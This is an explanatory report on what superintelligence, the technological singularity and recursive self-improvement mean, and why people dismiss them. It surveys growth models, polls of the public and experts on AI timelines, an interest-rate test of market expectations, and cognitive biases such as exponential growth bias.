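# Why superintelligence and the technological singularity are dismissed, and the case that self-improving AI would transform the world

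## What superintelligence, the singularity and self-improving AI mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes the world so quickly or so deeply that people can no longer use past experience to predict what will happen. Many people expect both to result from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. These ideas have different histories, and a person can accept some and reject others, though people often discuss them as a single idea to believe or disbelieve.

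### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

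Good's inference takes one step, and it relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other ingredient of research runs short. Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks much more accurate now that artificial neural networks underlie all the leading systems.

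Later writers mostly use the word "superintelligence", but they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Cunningham (2026) collects several definitions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, requires only that a system be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system could meet the second definition and still fall far short of the first.

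### Four meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In his colleague Stan Ulam's paraphrase, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to minds greater than human ones.

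Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations faster still would gain a similar advantage over humans. Vinge thought science-fiction writers noticed early how hard it was to predict what lay beyond the singularity, because they had to write specific stories about the future and kept running into an "opaque wall". He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

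Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Many later discussions skip this distinction. To illustrate it, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave "singularity" its most popular meaning, accelerating technological change. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's argument rests mainly on a long historical trend across many technologies, rather than on a machine that redesigns itself, and it ends with humans merging with their machines. He thought he could forecast this future by extending the trend, whereas Vinge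 thought the future beyond the singularity was unpredictable. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly. In the sense relevant here, a curve has a singularity if it climbs to infinity at a finite date. Some models of self-improving AI do this, but the infinity is almost never meant as a prediction, though critics sometimes read it as one. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes it will happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. Kurzweil likewise wrote that growth rates would stay finite but be so steep that they looked vertical.

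The fourth meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, which many writers simply call the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were confusing these meanings. He separated accelerating change, the unpredictable horizon and the intelligence explosion, and observed that their strong versions conflict, although their modest versions support each other. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who thought nobody could see past that arrival. It also contradicts Good, since smarter designers ought to improve chips faster than the old trend.

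Evidence against one meaning may therefore not count against the others. If Kurzweil's historical curves turn out to be badly drawn, Good's argument is no weaker. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic, says a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that the acceleration ends in a break in human history. He specifies that the quantity he has in mind is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes the assumptions about growth after that.

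### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Doubling times are the easiest way to compare those assumptions. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas exponential growth adds the same percentage, so each doubling takes equally long. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and the whole lake seven doublings later.

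In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings occur before a fixed date. Ord points out a neglected class of curves that grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Their doubling times also shrink, but too slowly to add up to a finite total. The table gives a simple example of each type, with a first doubling time of one year.

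| Type of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1,023 years |
| Exponential | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Faster than exponential, never infinite | 1 year | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | just under 3 years |
| Hyperbolic | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | just under 2 years |

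In the hyperbolic case, every doubling after the tenth happens in roughly the last seventeen hours before the two-year mark. Thorstad cites a model of this type from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that model, machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, and it passes a thousand times its starting level a few days before the curve reaches infinity at month 18.

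In these debates, "accelerating" can mean that something grows by a larger amount each year or that its growth rate rises. Something that grows by a steady two percent a year accelerates only in the first sense. Its growth is exponential, but nobody would call it an explosion, since Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at that pace would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that passed last month. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the doubling time on their curve was about 30 years in 1960 and would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the calculation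 had a margin of five and a half years either way. Even so, the curve's projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) quotes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Then they failed, because people chose to have fewer children.

Thorstad uses this case to warn against assuming that a period of fast growth will continue indefinitely, and the warning is fair. Ord answers this kind of objection by saying that a hyperbola can still describe a long period of growth very well before some limit slows it. For AI, the practical question is how far growth will go before it slows, and the absurdity of infinite growth doesn't settle that.

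### Recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly began with Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. It spread far beyond specialists in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic reported how much of its own engineering its models were doing. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many observers responded that there was a large gap between AI that writes code on request and AI that manages the whole effort of improving itself.

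Part of that disagreement is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sorted the competing uses of the term. All of them involve AI models' capabilities contributing to the improvement of AI models. For Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's report, reserve the term for AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. People who agree on every fact about what happens inside the laboratories can therefore still disagree about whether RSI has been under way for years or has not begun.

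Cunningham and Whitfill responded by dropping RSI as a technical term. Ord kept it but defined it very broadly, to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that either explode or fizzle out. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in Ord's sense. Because that sense is so broad, saying that RSI is happening conveys very little, and the strength of the loop has to be described separately.

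Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or the computing power used for training. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter test. Full automation of research means that AI does all the research, but progress could still slow down if good ideas became scarce fast enough.

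An observer cannot judge the strength of the self-improvement loop directly from the pace of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a series of cycles in which a small improvement can grow or fade from one cycle to the next. In this model, other sources can drive rapid progress while the loop stays weak, and the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

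### Three claims in one

People who take superintelligence seriously tend to make several claims at once. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes three in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The first is that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, dramatically speeding up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps squeezing a century of technological progress into a decade.

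Each claim combines a direction, a speed and a scale. With automated research, a sceptic might dispute the direction by denying that AI is taking over a growing share of the work. Another might accept that trend but dispute the speed, expecting the takeover to need decades. A third might expect it soon but dispute the scale, thinking it will make progress only modestly faster. With superintelligence, the direction is towards machines that outdo the best people in more and more fields. The speed is how soon this follows automated research, and the scale is how far ahead the machines get and in how many fields people still do better. Few people deny that AI will change the economy, but they disagree about whether the change will take years or decades, and whether it will resemble the effect of electricity or be unprecedented.

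Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that becomes very good at improving algorithms but improves little at the broader tasks that the economy pays for. Research would then speed up dramatically while daily life changed slowly. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whom Cunningham quotes, argue that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research alone might not.

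Someone who says "I don't believe in the singularity" could thus think that no machine can match a human mind, or could expect superintelligence in 2060. Williams sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is progressing rapidly but doubts the forecasts based on that progress. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and he finds no decisive argument even for that.

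As of December 2026, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. Length here means the number of hours a task takes a skilled person. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI is also speeding up AI research, although a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September suggests that this feedback is too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself.

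## How near and how likely people think superhuman AI is

When a pollster asks Americans when superhuman AI will arrive, about half choose a date within the next five years. But answers to other questions imply a much slower pace, and there is little sign that people are planning for an early arrival.

### Early dates from the American public

The most direct evidence comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Forty-nine percent expected superhuman AI within five years. The same share expected AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks ("expert-level" AI) within two years. Respondents answered the question "When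 do you think the following will be developed?" by choosing one of eight options, which ranged from "already exists" to "never" and "not sure".

Because a campaigning organization sponsored the poll, its wording is worth checking, though the sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the descriptions respondents read. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

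Respondents did not simply repeat an early date from that passage, though it could easily have suggested one to someone who had never thought about the matter. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, and as a group they put about three years between the two. On a separate question, 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent it. Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Of the high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, compared with 54% of the low scorers. But among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 36% expected superhuman AI to be prevented, a larger share than at any other level.

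The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, had found similar dates two years earlier in AIMS, its nationally representative survey of US adults. The 2023 survey asked respondents to guess how many years away different kinds of AI were. The median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for superintelligence. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) leaves out everyone who answered "never", so these medians cover only people who expect such AI to exist someday. The median for "human-level" AI was also five years, three years later than for AGI, even though AGI usually means something close to human-level AI. Many respondents probably weren't sure how the terms differ.

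GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 survey report, found that the American public saw a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within ten years. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the survey came years before ChatGPT, so the short timelines of 2025 can't simply be a reaction to recent progress. In one of its yearly polls, Public First, a British research firm, found that 55% of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before.

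Several of the more careful polls published in 2026 contain no question about superhuman AI, so it is hard to tell whether the dates people give for its arrival have changed since 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI's expected effects over ten years. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers competition between countries and had 3,488 respondents in June. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about risks, benefits and morality. Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is also rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out.

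### How wording changes the answer

Less than three weeks after the Future of Life Institute's survey closed, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults a very different question for Yahoo. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% rated it likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence". Very few respondents to the institute's survey had chosen "never".

Opinion can't have swung that far in a month, so the difference must come mostly from the questions. The institute's respondents read a description of superhuman AI and then chose from a list of dates that included "never" as one of its eight options. Yahoo's respondents rated a single, rather reassuring sentence, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters show them. People may also take "human intelligence" to include judgement and feeling, which they wouldn't read into "cognitive tasks". According to the headline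 on Android Central's article, most respondents in the same Yahoo poll also thought that AI would destroy humanity one day. If so, at least a tenth of respondents rated both outcomes as likely, which is odd, though not strictly contradictory.

Experts are just as sensitive to wording. The best-known example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of all occupations by 2116.

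Both questions were about what is technically feasible, so PYMNTS, a trade publication, is wrong to attribute the gap to society changing more slowly than technology allows. Researchers were estimating when occupations would become automatable, whether or not any employer chose to automate them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats humans at every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks apparently added 69 years to the estimate. Anyone who quotes only 2047, or only 2116, can make the same researchers look like believers or sceptics.

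The format of a forecasting question does not always affect the answers. In 2024, AI researchers and members of the public forecast when AI systems would have subjective experience. Some questions asked for a probability by a fixed date, and others for the date at which the probability would reach a fixed level. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two formats, or between researchers and the public. These forecasts were not about superhuman AI, but they suggest that the description of the event may matter more than the form of the answer.

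Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from more than a decade ago, which asked what would follow once human-level machine intelligence existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance that they would within 30 years. People from the AGI research community put the 30-year figure at 90%, whereas a group of leading AI researchers put it at 50%. In a more recent group of AI forecasters, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, a research group, describes these forecasters as roughly "junior AI professionals", with views that are common among people who work on AI safety. People who already think AI will matter enormously are presumably more likely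 to sign up to forecast it.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public compared

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by putting the same detailed questions to AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

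One question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which METR calls its time horizon. Another used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (epoch).

| LEAP question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
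|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's level on the scale by 2040 (mean), forecast in summer 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, forecast in spring 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

When the survey wave opened, the best 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while panelists were still filling in the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two forecasts in the table.

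Getting from there to eight hours takes about 1.4 more doublings. If the 80% horizon has kept pace with the 50% horizon, which doubles every three to four months, AI would have reached eight hours by about October 2026. That would be more than a year before the superforecasters' date and about a decade before the public's. This is only an extrapolation, and reliability on long tasks could improve more slowly than the 50% horizon. But even if the 80% horizon took a year to double, it would pass eight hours by late 2027.

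The public's answer of 2037 is also hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's result. An AI that exceeded the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks could surely complete a day's programming, so anyone who expects superhuman AI by 2030 should expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by then. The two surveys sampled different people, and the LEAP respondents had to think about a specific measurement. Even so, the most likely explanation is that many people believe only weakly that superhuman AI will arrive early, and do not use that belief when they answer other questions.

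Experts show the opposite pattern, expecting faster progress than the public on particular tasks but giving late dates for general ability. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and superforecasters said 2047. This test is strict because it covers every such occupation. Superintelligence is a stricter test still, yet half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected it about 20 years sooner than LEAP's experts expected AGI.

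Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the public with experts on 68 earlier LEAP forecasts and confirms the difference on particular tasks. The two groups agreed on only 9% of the forecasts about capabilities. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. But the public gave a higher chance than the experts did that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

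### Saying "soon" and acting on it

Americans say they are worried about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would do so. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% think this. Most people want to slow AI development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

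Fewer people report these worries when asked about their own lives. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it was that risky for themselves. Stanford HAI reports that in an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025, only 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely. If superhuman AI were five years away, most desk jobs would be at risk soon afterwards, so people who expected it ought to be less sure of keeping theirs.

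The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller gap. In its survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, 29% worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. But 30% of the sample had no job, so about four in ten workers were worried. In the next wave, in June and July, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain accept the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Job losses on that scale would not require superhuman AI, and they may be easier to imagine.

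Politics offers a little more evidence of action. Just before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. However, answering a poll doesn't require people to act on their views, and a voter can oppose superintelligence but choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. Opposition to new data centres, which house the computers that run AI, rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two survey waves in 2026. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed over that period, so the rise probably has more to do with electricity bills, land and noise than with superintelligence.

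Pollsters rarely ask whether people have changed what they study or how much they save because of AI. Interest rates are indirect evidence about saving.

### The interest-rate test

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They later set out the method in their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, and they have no reason to save for that date if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers must offer a higher real rate. Long-term real rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to bring either abundance or extinction.

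The standard formula is r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also showed that, across countries, real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because long-term real rates were low when they first wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Investors who correctly expected it sooner could have profited by betting that rates would rise.

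A simple calculation shows how much this test can detect. Take a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years, and set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. With steady growth of 2%, the bond yields 3% a year. Now suppose that growth jumps to 30% for the last ten of those years. Investors who were certain of the jump would demand a yield of about 12%. If they thought its probability was p, the bond's price per dollar of payment would be

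(1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−3.7).

The yield is 5.1% if investors give the transformation even odds, and only 3.7% if they give it a 20% chance. The effect is small because a dollar is worth little to people in the rich future, so the ordinary future accounts for nearly all of the bond's price. A 20% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect. Low real rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a one-in-five chance, because government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily move real rates by 0.7 percentage points.

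In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. If investors were becoming convinced that an intelligence explosion was near, yields should have risen. The study covers only a few releases, all before the much stronger models of 2026.

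### Denial, low priority and slow effects

Only a minority of people seem to deny outright that robots will ever be more intelligent than humans. YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, a twice-yearly tracker of about 2,000 British adults, asks respondents to pick the statement they most agree with. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) documents the American version, whose options include that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that they will be able to become so in the future, and that they never will. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) gives the British figures as 50% for "in the future", 19% for the opposite view and 18% for "don't know". In another British poll by YouGov, 20% doubted that robots would ever match human intelligence, while 21% thought they had already surpassed it. "In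 the future" could mean 2030 or 2300, and someone thinking of 2300 may be as dismissive in practice as someone who says never. The 61% in Yahoo's poll also suggests that many people will agree with a denial they wouldn't volunteer.

Giving the subject low priority is probably more common. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks but overestimated how much public attention AI would get as an issue. Public concern has become more visible since then, but much of it is about people misusing AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. People who worry more about misuse can still believe in superintelligence, but that worry gives them little reason to think about it often.

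Many others expect AI to keep improving but think its effects will be slow or limited. According to the LEAP forecasts that Stanford HAI collected, the public expects generative AI to assist with 10% of US working hours by 2030, and experts expect 18%. Experts take AI's potential seriously, but most expect effects well short of a singularity. Among experts who answered both LEAP waves, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely description of AI in 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. On average, experts now give a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans.

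## Habits of thought that make the idea seem remote

Many people who predict superhuman AI soon do not act as if they expect it, and others expect AI to change little. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several habits of thought that could explain this. The experiments behind them mostly concern epidemics, savings and a room full of smoke, so applying their results to beliefs about AI is reasoning by analogy. Other habits make superintelligence seem more certain or more imminent than the evidence warrants.

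### Underestimating compounding growth

People tend to expect a growing quantity to increase by similar amounts each period, even when it grows by a constant percentage. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Someone who sees the first one-hour gain and expects another every four months will predict ten-hour tasks after three years. The correct answer is 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, because three years contain nine doublings. At the rate this person expects, AI would take about 170 years to reach 512 hours.

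Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarised the pattern in a formula. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people's guesses follow y = αe^(βbx), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. Participants expected compounding, but at far too low a rate. With β at 0.2, someone would treat a four-month doubling time as if it were 20 months, and would predict tasks of only three and a half hours after three years, which is even lower than the straight-line forecast.

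Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But later studies support its finding. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more and save less than otherwise similar households.

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele described an epidemic with 974 cases to Swiss university students and asked how many people would be infected after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). The correct answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among students told that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Most students expected other participants to guess too low, which means many must have known about the bias and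 still guessed too low themselves.

Simple changes in how a problem is presented can reduce people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had some Americans estimate future cases in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who went straight to the final number, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) reduced the bias by showing people raw numbers instead of a graph. METR is therefore probably right to report a doubling time, though its charts may help less.

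*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people not understanding exponential growth, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes much the same claim. Both infer this from the general bias, and direct tests of whether it affects beliefs about AI are hard to find.

The LEAP survey allows a rough check of whether people forecast AI progress by extending a straight line. In the spring 2026 wave, the public expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2037. A straight line from METR's measurement when the wave opened to the public's forecast for the end of 2026 would get there in spring 2029, so respondents can't simply have extended a line. They may have expected progress to slow down, or given little thought to whether their answers were consistent. Forecasters also don't underestimate every technology. According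 to *Assessing near-term accuracy*, superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology.

Expecting a slowdown can be reasonable, since many things that grow exponentially at first, including epidemics, level off later. Schonger and Sele told participants how fast cases would grow, but AI forecasters have no guarantee that a trend will last. Exponential growth bias is a good explanation when someone accepts that a trend will continue and still gets the result badly wrong, but a poor one when someone doubts that the trend will continue.

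### Strangeness and resemblance to films

A person who hears that machines may soon outthink everyone might conclude that the claim is probably false because it sounds absurd. Yudkowsky called this the absurdity heuristic in 2007. He objected that people judge absurdity by what they are used to, and that history is full of events earlier generations would have found absurd.

Films also make the idea seem remote, because someone who has seen *The Terminator* recognises the plot and infers that the claim is fiction too. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists critics' descriptions of worries about AI, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "magical thinking", to show how dismissive the critics are. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who told the US Congress that people outside the industry often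 treat talk of AGI as a science-fiction dream or a marketing ploy.

Screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting, so the existence of a film is almost no evidence about whether something like it will happen. Stories about flights to the Moon did not make the Apollo landings any less likely. An idea's strangeness is better evidence against it, because most claims that the world is about to change completely have been false. Giving such a claim a low starting probability can therefore be a reasoned objection as well as a reflex.

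Evidence that strangeness by itself makes people think superintelligence is less likely is mostly anecdotal. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, recalls that the idea's outlandishness was what most held him back from believing it. He also hesitated to mention the idea to people who might think less of his judgement.

### Thinking of distant things abstractly

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about things more abstractly the further away they seem. *Harmonic Analysis of Social Cognition* (2021) describes findings that this applies to distance in time and space, social distance, and how unlikely an event is. For most people, superintelligence is in the future, hypothetical, and unlike anyone they know. They will probably think of it as "technology changing society" and are unlikely to picture the day their own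 employer stops needing them.

The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* compares arguments about superintelligence to a flammable gas without the added smell that makes people notice a leak. It says that people sound sad or angry when they discuss losing their jobs to AI, whereas experts often sound flat when they discuss human extinction.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on whether distant risks can be made to feel closer. Participants worked with an AI to imagine an episode about science funding in one experiment and satellite security in the other. They felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but their policy attitudes changed less reliably. If the same holds for the risks of AI, a more vivid picture of superintelligence would mainly change how people feel about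 it.

The theory explains a lack of urgency better than it explains disbelief. Someone can agree in the abstract that superhuman AI will arrive within five years and never ask what that would mean for a 25-year mortgage. That would fit the polls, in which people give early dates but don't seem to plan around them.

### Taking cues from calm bystanders

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of responding, a group would have failed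 to respond less than 2% of the time. The students apparently took each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Yudkowsky used the experiment to argue that fire alarms matter less as evidence of fire than people think. Smoke from under a door is better evidence, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when an alarm rings, because the alarm lets everyone know that leaving is acceptable. He thinks people who hesitate are mainly afraid of looking foolish. He argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI, meaning no event would make it socially safe for everyone to take AGI seriously in time.

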